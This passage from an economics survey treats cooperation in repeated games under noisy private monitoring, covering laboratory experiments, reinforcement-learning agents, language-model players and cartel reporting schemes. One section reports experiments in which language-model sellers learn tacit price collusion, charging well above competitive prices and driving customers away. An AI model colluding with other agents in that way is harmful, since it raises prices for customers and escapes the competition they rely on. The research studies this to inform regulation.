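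The running count was the most popular cooperative strategy under private monitoring. It starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal, falls by one after a bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates while the count is zero or higher. This works like a short, continuous review. In the running example, with early rounds given more weight, as they are in the score, the player cooperates almost all the time with a steady cooperator and about 14 per cent of the time with a steady defector.

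Lenient strategies had an estimated share of 33 per cent under perfect monitoring, 48 per cent under public monitoring and 51 per cent under private monitoring. The estimated difference between perfect and private monitoring is not statistically significant, but people's choices also suggest that they were more lenient when signals were noisy. Among people who had always cooperated and seen only good signals, a first bad signal reduced cooperation significantly more under perfect monitoring than in either noisy treatment.

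### More and less accurate private signals

To find out how people respond to the amount of noise, Kayaba and colleagues recruited 224 students at the University of Tokyo. The private signals were 90 per cent accurate for half of the students and 70 per cent accurate for the rest. With g = ℓ = 2/9, defecting earned a player little more than cooperating, and with δ = 29/30, games lasted 30 rounds on average. Each student played five games.

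| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Retaliation intensity | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Intensity required for equilibrium | 0.235 | 0.470 |

In a generous tit-for-tat equilibrium, players should retaliate twice as strongly when signal accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent. The students retaliated somewhat less at 70 per cent than at 90. An earlier experiment by the same group, with accuracies of 90 and 60 per cent, also found weaker retaliation at the lower accuracy.

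A student who cooperated gave up 0.222 in that round. Given the observed intensities, the partner's response in the next round was worth 0.345 on average when signals were accurate, so cooperating brought a net gain of 0.123. When signals were inaccurate, the response was worth only 0.137, so cooperating brought a net loss of 0.086. A purely selfish student in the less accurate treatment should therefore have defected in every round, yet students there cooperated about 60 per cent of the time.

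The pooled intensities give extra weight to cooperative people, who tend to see more good signals. If every student counts equally, the intensities fall to 0.297 and 0.247. Cooperation still makes money with accurate signals, though less, and still loses money with inaccurate ones.

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that people also became more lenient as public signals became noisier. Participants saw a number that tended to be higher when both players cooperated. As the noise increased, they waited for a lower number before they started to punish, and a smaller recovery in the number was enough for them to cooperate again. Payoffs fell as noise increased, but under high noise they exceeded the theoretical maximum for selfish players who use symmetric public strategies.

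### Waiting for a second bad signal or forgiving at random

The estimates from New York suggest that many people wait for several bad signals before they punish. Kayaba and colleagues concluded instead that most of their students reacted to the latest signal but punished only some of the time. Their list of strategies included 45 that each combined a probability of cooperating after a good signal with a probability of cooperating after a bad one. Those that respond to signals had an estimated share of 52.6 per cent with accurate signals and 58.5 per cent with inaccurate ones, compared with 37.5 and 21.0 per cent for strategies that wait for several bad signals.

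Much of the disagreement may come from the lists of candidate strategies, because those in the New York study never randomise. Suppose someone forgives 63 per cent of bad signals at random. If the partner cooperates and ε = 0.1, nine in ten bad signals follow a good one. After these isolated bad signals, tit-for-tat predicts defection and is right 37 per cent of the time, while a rule that defects only after two bad signals in a row predicts cooperation and is right 63 per cent of the time. If the list contains only these two rules, the method will tend to classify the person as lenient and treat the remaining defections as mistakes.

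A weakness of the longer list is that its generous tit-for-tat strategies ignore the player's own action in the previous round, which seems to matter a great deal. In the private treatment in New York, people cooperated after 92 per cent of good signals if they had just cooperated, but after only 35 per cent if they had just defected. After bad signals, the rates were 47 and about 10 per cent. Habitual defectors account for some of this gap, since they defect whatever they see. But Yves Breitmoser found in 2015 that a random strategy that also responds to the player's own last action describes behaviour under perfect monitoring well.

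The Tokyo estimates do not clearly separate the two explanations either. With accurate signals, the most common strategy, with an estimated share of 15.6 per cent, was a mixture of both, whose users always forgive one bad signal and forgive a second in a row half the time. The difference between the 52.6 and 37.5 per cent shares could easily be due to chance. But games were also longer in Tokyo and cooperation cost less, so the two groups may really have behaved differently.

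In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) estimate both the strategies and their shares from the data instead of using a fixed list of strategies. This lets them find random strategies without choosing the probabilities in advance.

### Public noise and larger groups

Leniency is also common when people share the same noisy record. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had people play a game in which the computer sometimes changed a player's action. Both players saw the actions carried out, but not what the other had intended. People were more lenient and forgiving than under perfect monitoring, and a little noise did not reduce cooperation. But when the error rate rose from 1/16 to 1/8, cooperative strategies became less common. The share of people who waited for several bad signals before punishing also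 fell somewhat, as it did in Tokyo, even though noisier signals give players more reason to collect evidence first.

The benefit of sharing signals seems to depend on the payoffs. *Private Monitoring Revisited* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) compared public and private signals in games with several sets of payoffs. Public signals increased cooperation only when its benefit to the partner was small relative to its cost. In those games, people were also more lenient and forgiving with public signals.

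Public signals can reveal more when their errors are correlated. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) gave some pairs signals that were always identical when both players had chosen the same action, and independent when their actions differed. Different signals therefore meant that one player had cooperated and the other had defected. At an error rate of 0.1, a single defection would produce different signals 82 per cent of the time. If players punished only when the signals differed, they would never punish a pair in which both had cooperated. But people may not notice this. Bao and colleagues cite studies in other settings suggesting that people may struggle to draw correct inferences from correlated information.

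Cooperation breaks down much more easily when partners change every round. John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009) compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 people in which the computer drew new pairs each round. Players saw their current partner's action exactly but learned nothing about the other pairs. In theory, the contagion strategies described earlier can sustain cooperation under these conditions if the group is small enough, but even groups that small failed to sustain it. In later experiments, Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and colleagues found cooperation among changing partners only in very small groups.

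### Why people cooperate so much

People in the laboratory could not be certain that their partner had cooperated, so they had less reason to dismiss a bad signal as noise. In the New York private treatment, 39 per cent of players defected in the first round, so a bad first-round signal was correct about 85 per cent of the time, and it made sense to take it seriously. After many good signals, the partner was more likely to be cooperative, so it made sense to overlook a single bad one.

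Cooperating also scored higher than defecting against this mixture of people. If partners had followed the estimated strategies exactly, someone who always cooperated would have scored about 0.57, compared with 0.25 for someone who always defected. The estimates imply that people departed from their strategies in about 15 per cent of choices, and allowing for that reduces the advantage to about 0.1.

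People also did not need to be very optimistic about their partners to start cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure the risk of cooperating as the share of partners who must use grim trigger for grim trigger to do as well as constant defection. Dvorak and Fehrler extended this measure to noisy signals. In the running example, the share is 4 per cent under perfect monitoring and 13 per cent under private monitoring. Both are low, which may help explain why the two treatments had similar cooperation rates. Dvorak and Fehrler note that nobody had yet shown whether the measure predicts cooperation when signals are noisy.

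Self-interest cannot explain the Tokyo results, where cooperation lost money in the less accurate treatment. Matsushima (2019), in *Behavioral Theory of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds the assumption that players feel guilty if they defect after a good signal and annoyed if they cooperate after a bad one. Players are also sometimes "naive" and choose as if by tossing a coin. Matsushima (2020) attributes this randomness to limited reasoning, changing moods and the complexity of the game.

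With accurate signals, students retaliated more strongly than equilibrium requires, so cooperating earned more than defecting even after a bad signal. Annoyance worth 0.123 (about 5.5 points) would cancel that gain and make them willing to defect. With inaccurate signals, guilt worth 0.086 (about 3.9 points) would make them willing to cooperate after a good signal. Both amounts are small in a game where mutual cooperation earned 60 points per round. Barton's small grudge works the same way as annoyance.

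The model can therefore make it an equilibrium for players to retaliate less when signals are less accurate. This is not an independent test of the model, because Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2018), in *Psychological Aspect of Monitoring Accuracy in Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, assume the observed pattern and work backwards to the emotions and randomness that would produce it. In their solution, players are most naive at a medium level of accuracy, with guilt below that level and annoyance above it.

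The model also fits the averages in the less accurate treatment poorly. Defecting earned more there, and guilt applies only after a good signal, so in the model all cooperation after a bad signal comes from naivety. To cooperate after 44 per cent of bad signals, students would have to choose at random about 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, the model allows cooperation after at most 56 per cent of good signals, but students cooperated after 73 per cent. Some of them probably wanted to cooperate even after a bad signal, which fits the estimate that about 12 per cent of students in this treatment always cooperated.

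A simpler possibility is that people try to treat their partners as they think their partners treated them. We can use the cooperation rates in Tokyo to calculate how often the signals were right. Bad signals were correct about 62 per cent of the time in the accurate treatment and 61 per cent in the inaccurate one, because more people defected when signals were inaccurate. The reliability of good signals fell much further, from 98 to 78 per cent. The gap between the chance that the partner had cooperated after a good signal and after a bad one therefore shrank from 60 to 39 percentage points. If people responded in proportion to this gap, retaliation would be about two thirds as strong with inaccurate signals. It was about four fifths as strong, which is much closer to this prediction than to the doubling that equilibrium requires.

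Other evidence suggests that people respond to a partner's intentions. In a 2015 study, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber told players what their partner had intended as well as what had happened, and the players mostly ignored accidental outcomes. With private signals, people have to guess at intentions, and reciprocity alone does not determine how they will treat a partner who may have cheated.

### Stakes, learning and known error rates

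The participants were mainly students and the stakes were small. People in New York earned an average of about $33 for a 100-minute session. In Tokyo, cooperating when signals were inaccurate cost about 3.5 yen per round, or roughly three US cents. Students may have accepted that cost out of kindness or failed to notice it. Larger stakes could change their behaviour, especially where cooperation loses money.

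People also had limited time to learn. In New York, players cooperated about 25 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one in the first game, and more than 50 points more often in the last. The Tokyo students became more cooperative over the first few games when signals were accurate, but changed little over the last three. The full record that the New York players received after each game probably helped them learn how other people behaved, and few people outside a laboratory get such a record.

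In both main experiments, the two players had the same payoffs and equally accurate signals, and their errors were independent. The experiments therefore do not show how people respond when one player's signals are more accurate than the other's, or when the same chance event misleads both. Participants also knew the error rate and the chance that the game would continue, whereas a firm that loses customers usually has to estimate how many it would have lost by chance.

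## AI agents that see only part of what their partners do

The people in these experiments had to learn how to treat an unreliable signal. A programmer can instead build an agent that applies a fixed rule exactly. But in most settings, no signal is simply "good" or "bad". A partner cooperates or cheats through a long series of small actions, including many that the agent can't see. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proposed that the agent should watch only its own rewards and cooperate as long as they stay high enough.

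### A threshold on the agent's own rewards

The agent switches between a selfish policy and a cooperative one, which are rules for choosing an action based on what it can currently see. It learns both by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, while playing against a copy of itself. Each copy tries to raise its own reward when learning the selfish policy, and the sum of the two rewards when learning the cooperative one.

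Let ρ_CC be the agent's average reward over a very long game in which both players use the cooperative policy, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates with a selfish partner. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above

T = (1−α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

and plays selfishly otherwise. The slack α is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher α makes the agent more lenient.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees for very long games. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of two cooperators. The agent's total reward eventually exceeds the threshold by so much that bad luck will almost certainly never bring it back down, so the agent cooperates from then on. If the partner's behaviour leaves the agent with a long-run average below T, the agent ends up playing selfishly for good. The partner can then do no better than play selfishly too, so it averages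 no more than it would if both were selfish. The proof assumes that long-run averages do not depend on how the game starts and that the two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium.

In the running example, a cooperator's reward is 1.17 after a good signal and −0.53 after a bad one. An agent that has always cooperated can therefore work out the number of bad signals from its total reward, so the rule acts like a review that never restarts. With α = 0.05, T is 0.932, which is also the agent's average reward if it always cooperates and its partner defects in 5 per cent of rounds. A partner who defects slightly less often than that can continue indefinitely, averaging almost 1.018 instead of 1. The second guarantee does not cover this partner, who keeps the agent's average just above T, much as Stigler's price-cutter stays just below the threshold for suspicion.

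Luck and the starting position matter more in a short game, so the agent uses a threshold that changes over time. It simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a selfish player. At each step, it finds a low quantile of the cooperator's total reward in the first batch, such as the level that only 10 per cent of games fall below, and the average total in the second. The threshold is the sum of these two numbers, weighted by 1−α and α respectively, and the agent cooperates if its own total is higher.

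After ten rounds of the running example, with a 10 per cent quantile and α = 0.05, this threshold is 7.71. An agent that has cooperated throughout has a total of 8.30 after two bad signals and 6.61 after three. So it defects in the next round if it has seen three or more bad signals, which happens with 7 per cent of honest partners. With a higher quantile or a smaller α, the agent would catch more cheats but also punish more honest partners.

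### Fishing and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other's side. Fish appear at random, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so cooperators leave the young fish for their partner. Each agent must judge the other by the mature fish that arrive, which makes this a game of private monitoring.

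Agents with the threshold rule kept cooperating with cooperators, did well with one another, and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them. But they played only with partners that always cooperated, partners that always defected, and other threshold agents, so the experiment did not test the rule against a partner who occasionally takes a young fish.

The second test used the video game Pong, with rewards changed so that a player who scores gains 1 and the other loses 2. Together, the players do best by hitting the ball back and forth forever. Here the agents could see each other's actions, so Peysakhovich and Lerer could compare their rule with an earlier one. The earlier rule estimates how much the partner stands to gain from each uncooperative action and punishes when the total grows too large. In a riskier version of the game, a player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability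 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

| | Ordinary Pong: reward threshold | Ordinary Pong: watching actions | Risky Pong: reward threshold | Risky Pong: watching actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward against its own kind | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Agent's reward against a defector, relative to defecting too | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

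In ordinary Pong, the threshold rule did slightly better on all three measures. In risky Pong, with games of 1,000 steps, defectors exploited it and a partner gained 5.7 by defecting. In the ordinary game, an unconditional cooperator lost about 24 points to a defector, equivalent to about 12 scores. In the risky version, the victim has a 28 per cent chance of losing nothing from 12 scores. In that case, an agent that looks only at its rewards has no evidence of cheating.

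The guarantees still hold in risky Pong if the game is long enough, but the agent may take a very long time to detect a cheat whose actions rarely do visible harm. The rule based on the partner's actions avoids this delay, though agents using it earned less when paired with each other. It also can't be used in Fishery, where the partner's actions are hidden.

### Sellers that set prices

Economists have studied similar questions with pricing software, where cooperation means keeping prices high. Much of this work uses Q-learning, in which an algorithm learns the value of each price from the profits that follow. In 2020 Calvano and co-authors showed that such algorithms could learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Lee (2026) reviews this literature in *Who Leads and Who Collects* and reports that Calvano and co-authors obtained the same result under imperfect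 monitoring in 2021.

In more recent experiments, language models make the decisions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had two copies of an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, set prices for up to 1,000 periods. Each copy was told to maximise its long-run profit but did not know how demand depended on prices. The competitive price was about $1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about $1.92.

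When both sellers could see each other's past prices, they settled at an average of $1.80, or 22 per cent above the competitive price. When one saw only its own prices, sales and profits, the average fell to about $1.58, or 7 per cent above. In a typical run of this kind, the seller with less data held its price at $1.60. The other tried higher prices, got no response, and then undercut it at $1.55.

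Keppo and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which sellers use grim trigger and each detects a rival's price cut with some probability d. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ g/(g+d).

With g = 5/14 and δ = 0.9, each seller needs to detect only 4 per cent of defections for both to score 1. So little detection is enough because the model has no false alarms. A bad signal appears only if someone has cut the price, and both sellers see it, so they can start the punishment together. The model leaves out the central difficulty of private monitoring, which is that a signal may be false and the partner has not seen it.

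The experiment also has no noise, because sales depend only on the two prices. If both sellers charged $1.80 and one cut its price to $1.47, the other's sales would fall by 53 per cent. A seller that knew the demand formula could work out the rival's price exactly from its own sales. The seller with less data had to learn this relationship from experience, but unlike the firms in Stigler's cartel, it did not have to distinguish price cuts from random changes in demand. Keppo and colleagues also did not test two sellers that both lacked price data.

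The effect was smaller with GPT-5-mini, a newer closed model. Prices were 57 per cent above the competitive level when both sellers had full data and 42 per cent above when one had less. Unequal data removed about a quarter of the markup, compared with about two thirds in the first model. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, two GPT-5-mini sellers with full data cut their prices almost to cost.

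They also varied features unrelated to monitoring. Pairing a patient seller with one that considered only the current period reduced the markup from 22 to 10 per cent, while pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed it. They report a markup of 11 per cent with four sellers, but they measured it against the competitive price for two. Using the same demand formula, Lee calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. The four sellers' average price of $1.63 is about 23 per cent above that, so going from two sellers to four hardly reduced the markup.

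When sellers cooperate and charge $1.80 instead of $1.47, customers pay 22 per cent more, and the share who buy from neither seller rises from about 6 to 18 per cent. Better monitoring between sellers can therefore harm everyone else. Keppo and colleagues see their result as support for limits on the exchange of price data, such as those the US Department of Justice sought in its case against RealPage, whose pricing software used competitors' nonpublic information.

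### Language models and noisy actions

Most studies of language models in repeated dilemmas let each model see exactly what the others did. For example, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large the full history before every move. It added noise only to the artificial games used to train a program to recognise strategies.

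Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did test noise. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, to write strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs and matched them in games of 1,000 rounds. Each player got 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In the noisy games, the computer reversed each action with probability 0.1, and both programs saw the resulting action. The table gives the average points per round in games between strategies that the models wrote when instructed to be cooperative.

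| How the model received the task | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| The same, followed by self-criticism and a rewrite | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Story about a real-world situation | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With this much noise, two players who always tried to cooperate would get 2.89 points per round, and two tit-for-tat players would get 2.25 in the long run. Under the first two prompts, Claude's strategies therefore did worse than tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues observed that these strategies often compared their own total score with the opponent's. This may have contributed to the poor results, since one accident can leave a gap in the scores for many rounds. Strategies that began from a real-world story did much better.

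Willis and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Noise usually made strategies written to be aggressive more likely to take over. With Claude's rewritten strategies and equal starting numbers, this happened in 37 per cent of runs with noise and 16 per cent without. They argue that noise protects a player who cheats only now and then, because the opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

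An agent might do better if it explicitly estimated what its partner intended. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built agents that do this using Bayes' rule rather than a language model. The agents know the true error rate, ε, and learn how their partner tends to respond. Both players see the actions carried out but not the intentions behind them. An agent that considers a single observation concludes that a defection was probably accidental if its prior belief that the partner meant to cooperate was above 1−ε. At ε = 0.1 this threshold is 0.9, which agrees with the earlier example of even odds.

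Two such agents cooperated almost perfectly without noise. As the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, mutual cooperation fell sharply to about a quarter of rounds. The agents could still read the evidence almost as well as before. Even at 15 per cent, five observations were enough to tell a consistent cooperator from a consistent defector about 97 per cent of the time. But each agent had retaliated after some accidents, the other had correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate, and both had come to expect defection. Cooperation did not collapse when the agents played against a partner that always used tit-for-tat, whose strategy could not change in this way.

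They also did better when they learned slowly. In preliminary runs at an error rate of 10 per cent, agents that planned three rounds ahead earned 2.76 points per round if they revised their model of the partner every 50 rounds, but only 1.79 if they revised it every five. Frequent revision made them respond to runs of bad luck. Long reviews reduce mistaken punishment for a similar reason.

In another group of experiments, the models see a total instead of individual actions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro choose how much to produce or how much to bid for a shared resource. The agents moved towards the outcome with the highest total payoff when they could see what each of the others had done, but they behaved erratically and did not reach that outcome when they saw only the sum of the actions.

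The sum was exact and was all an agent needed to calculate its own payoff. An agent could not tell from the sum who had stopped cooperating, so it could not direct its response at one player. But agents in this condition also did not know how many others there were, which may explain part of the difference.

Yao and colleagues also ran a small test of retaliation with two agents and fully visible actions. Both agents had settled on producing 3.75 units, the cooperative amount, when the experimenters made one produce 5.625. The other then raised its output to 5, but returned to 3.75 as soon as the first cut its output to 2.5. Yao and colleagues' example of a cooperative prompt includes instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation, so such instructions may account for some of this behaviour. Other models may be slower to resume cooperating. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning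 Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models were slow to trust a partner again after a betrayal.

In two further studies, reports about actions are unreliable. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), language models play a group version of the stag hunt in which some of the reported actions are false, but everyone can read the transcript of reports. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents learn about one another through public gossip. In its theoretical result, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by the benefit, which is 0.26 in the running example. In the supporting argument, recipients of help report truthfully what happened.

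None of these experiments gives each language model its own noisy signal that its partner cannot see, so noisy private monitoring remains untested for language models. Nobody has estimated the models' retaliation intensity either, so it cannot be compared with the 0.366 that generous tit-for-tat requires in the running example, or with the figures for students in Tokyo.

### Which assumptions change for AI agents

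If two copies of the same model read the same ambiguous log, they are likely to misread it in the same way, so their signals are close to public. If each copy reads a separate report about the other, using the same model does not by itself make their errors coincide. Correlated errors can make plain grim trigger an equilibrium, but they can also ruin a simple five-round review. Generous tit-for-tat works whatever the correlation, so it is a safer choice for a designer who does not know how the errors are related.

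Some evidence suggests that copies of the same model behave alike. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed copies of a Llama 4 model on networks used in an earlier experiment with people. On a regular grid, the share of rounds in which an individual cooperated varied less among the copies (standard deviation 0.07) than among the people (0.17). On an irregular network, the standard deviations were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.16. These figures cover only how often each copy cooperated overall, so copies with the same average could still make their mistakes at different times.

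Similarity does not guarantee cooperation either. In Lee's markets, where four sellers could all see every price, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion and copies of GPT-5 nano captured none. On average, markets with a mix of models were about as collusive as markets with a single model. However, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling two models a score of how similar they are can induce them to cooperate.

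Knowing that a partner is a copy can also weaken the threat of punishment. An agent that knows its partner runs the same program with the same instructions has less doubt about that partner than people in the laboratory had, so it has more reason to dismiss a bad signal as noise. Some doubt remains because language models usually choose their output partly at random. Unless the agents can bind themselves, for example by contract or by letting each other inspect their code, this knowledge brings them closer to the case in which trigger strategies fail to sustain cooperation.

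Agents that interact more often can discount the future less from one round to the next. Suppose two agents value a payoff tomorrow at 0.9 of the same payoff today. If they interact 100 times a day, their discount factor per interaction is about 0.999. At an error rate of 0.1, they can use the 100-round review described earlier and score 0.992, compared with 0.968 for the five-round review. With roughly 150 interactions a day, they could use the thousand-round review and cooperate even if 40 per cent of their signals were wrong. They would also need only days to collect the hundreds of observations needed to detect a partner that cheats occasionally.

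These gains require a new signal of the same quality from every interaction, and nearly independent errors. If the agents only divide a day's business into 100 parts, each part may reveal only a hundredth as much. Detectability then shrinks in proportion to 1−δ, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that interacting faster helps little or not at all. Current language models can also be slow. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a game of 1,000 periods took 48 to 72 hours, or about three to four minutes per period.

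An ordinary program can keep an exact count of bad signals over thousands of rounds, which long reviews require, but a language model sees only the history its designers give it. The sellers in the study by Keppo and colleagues saw up to 100 past periods. The sellers in Lee's study saw 20, plus a plan and a lesson they had written for themselves, each at most 40 words long. A model with a 20-round window cannot follow grim trigger reliably, because the defection that started the punishment eventually drops out of view. Twenty rounds are also far too few to identify an occasional cheat.

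*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of past rounds that language models could see from 0 to 80 in four repeated dilemmas and reports that seeing more rounds weakened their intention to cooperate. Designers may therefore do better to have ordinary software tally the past rounds and show the model only the result.

Error rates pose a harder problem, because most of the theory assumes that players know them. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents set their threshold by simulating the game, so an inaccurate simulation can give them the wrong threshold. Suppose an agent in the running example assumes an error rate of 0.1 and uses a slack of 0.05. If the true rate is 0.14, its average reward with an honest partner is exactly T. If the true rate is 0.2, two such agents average only 0.83 while both cooperate, below the minimum of 0.932 that each expects. Each will eventually treat the other as a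 cheat, and both will end up defecting for good, although neither tried to exploit the other.

An agent could try to estimate the error rate and the partner's intentions together. Mahadew and Shock suggest this as a next step but have not tested it. Since extra noise can make an honest partner look like an occasional cheat, the agent would probably need other evidence about the noise, such as signals about actions it already knows.

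## Turning private signals into shared evidence

The strategies so far take the players' signals as given, but players can often improve those signals by telling each other what they saw, giving up some payoff to observe more closely, or letting an outsider keep the record. In the running example, generous tit-for-tat scores 0.955 without these measures, so better evidence can add at most 0.045 per round. At an error rate of 0.3, better evidence can add up to 0.268, and at 0.4 generous tit-for-tat does not work.

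### Announcing signals

Suppose Ann and Bob each announce their signal after every round. If both are honest, they have a shared record and can start and end punishments together. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima used this idea to prove folk theorems for private signals. The announcements are cheap talk, meaning they don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can check them.

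The hard part is getting players to report their signals truthfully. If a bad report makes both players defect for a while, Ann will hide her bad signals, because she knows that Bob cooperated and that reporting him would only hurt them both. If Bob pays Ann a fine of 0.45 after each bad report, she will report a bad signal whatever she saw. Sugaya points out that no precise evidence can expose such a lie.

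*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) explains Kandori and Matsushima's solution, in which each player's report affects only the other players' future payoffs. A player therefore gains nothing by lying and is willing to tell the truth.

With three players, punishment need not waste anything. Carol reports on Bob, and if she reports that he defected, Bob pays a fine to Ann. Likewise, Ann reports on Carol, whose fine goes to Bob, and Bob reports on Ann, whose fine goes to Carol. Nobody's report changes their own payoff, and the fines deter defection and cancel out on average. Patient players without money can shift future payoffs between them instead. Kandori and Matsushima's theorem requires more than two players, because whenever two are suspected, the other players' signals must show which one deviated.

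With only two players, there is no third player to receive the fine. Bob must lose 0.45 after a bad report and Ann must not gain it, so the money is wasted. The expected loss is 0.045 per round, which leaves each player with 0.955, the same as they get from generous tit-for-tat without messages.

Two players can reduce the waste by reporting less often, and Compte's equilibria include such delays. If Ann and Bob report every two rounds and punish only when both signals about a player were bad, the loss falls by half, to 0.022 per round, ignoring discounting within the two rounds. But the penalty must rise tenfold, to about 4.5, so longer delays soon require very patient players.

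Another problem for two players is that an unlikely combination of reports may not show who lied. In Sugaya's 2012 proof for games with messages, both players can then return to the one-round equilibrium for a long time, which discourages lying without identifying the liar.

Naghizadeh and Liu apply these results to companies that agree to tell each other about cyberattacks. Disclosure helps the other companies but can damage a company's own reputation and share price. Each company also forms a private, fallible opinion about whether the others are hiding something. If the companies are patient enough, either a public rating of each company or a platform where they share their opinions can sustain almost full disclosure. Naghizadeh and Liu do not calculate how patient the companies must be.

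### Giving players a reason to be honest

A reporter who is indifferent between lying and telling the truth is in the same position as a player in a belief-free equilibrium. Even a slight burden from reporting, or a slight grudge, can determine whether the reporter tells the truth.

Correlated errors make it possible to reward honest reports. With a correlation of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, Ann thinks it 55 per cent likely that Bob saw a bad signal if she saw one, but only 5 per cent likely if she saw a good one. A small bonus for matching reports therefore makes honesty strictly better for her. With independent errors the probability is 10 per cent in both cases, so no bonus based on Bob's report can make her strictly prefer one report after a bad signal and a different one after a good signal. Strict equilibria of the two-round game failed for the same reason.

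In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, Richard McLean, Ichiro Obara and Andrew Postlewaite study equilibria in which, after every public history, a player loses at least a fixed amount η by choosing the wrong action or sending a false report that changes anyone's future payoffs. They give conditions for a folk theorem in which η stays the same however patient the players become. In Kandori and Matsushima's construction, by contrast, the strict incentive for honesty can vanish in the limit.

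A large margin can make punishment less effective. In the running example, someone who cooperates with a defector loses 0.357 in that round, so mutual defection satisfies the requirement for any η up to 0.357. For a larger η, the harshest punishments are unavailable because no equilibrium can push a player's score below η − 0.357.

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna (2016) use signals whose correlation depends on what the players do. Two firms' sales tend to move together when the firms charge similar prices, and less so when one undercuts the other. If the firms report their sales, a mismatch is evidence of a price cut, even though neither figure reveals much on its own.

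*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested whether people can use this kind of evidence. Students at the University of Konstanz played a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 0.8, δ = 0.8 and an error rate of 0.2. One treatment used the correlated signals described earlier, which differed only if the players had chosen different actions. In the other, the signals were always independent. Both players saw both signals, as if each had reported truthfully, so the experiment did not test whether people would lie.

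If players defect for ever after the first mismatch, cooperation is an equilibrium in the correlated treatment at any δ above 0.54. With independent signals, cooperation based on the public record requires a δ of at least 0.81, just above the value in the experiment. Theory therefore predicted more cooperation with correlated signals, but the rates were almost identical, at 78 per cent with correlation and 79 per cent without.

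Many people understood the correlated signals. An estimated 56 per cent used strategies that responded to mismatches, but most of these strategies never resumed cooperation after one. With independent signals, an estimated 76 per cent always cooperated. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal about their partner but not themselves, people cooperated again 79 per cent of the time with independent signals and 33 per cent with correlated ones. Better evidence made punishment more accurate but also more common, because some people did defect.

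The players could chat for two minutes before each game. Nearly all used the chat to coordinate, but they hardly ever discussed what to do if the signals differed. In an earlier experiment with independent errors, Dvorak and Fehrler found that a single conversation before the game led to high cooperation at first, but cooperation then declined steadily.

### How cartels shared their sales figures

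Outside the laboratory, some of the best evidence on reports and transfers comes from illegal cartels. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe one that five producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, ran in the early 1990s. Sellers and buyers negotiated prices privately, so a firm could not see its rivals' prices or sales. Each firm had a sales quota and reported its sales every month to an employee of one member, Ajinomoto, who compiled a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from those that had fallen short of theirs.

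The citric acid cartel had a similar system and hired Swiss auditors to check the reports. At a meeting in 1991, its members decided that one firm had to buy 7,000 tons from another. The vitamin cartels also compared sales with quotas every quarter and compensated firms that had fallen short. *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* lists outside auditors and sales reports among the common ways cartels monitor their members.

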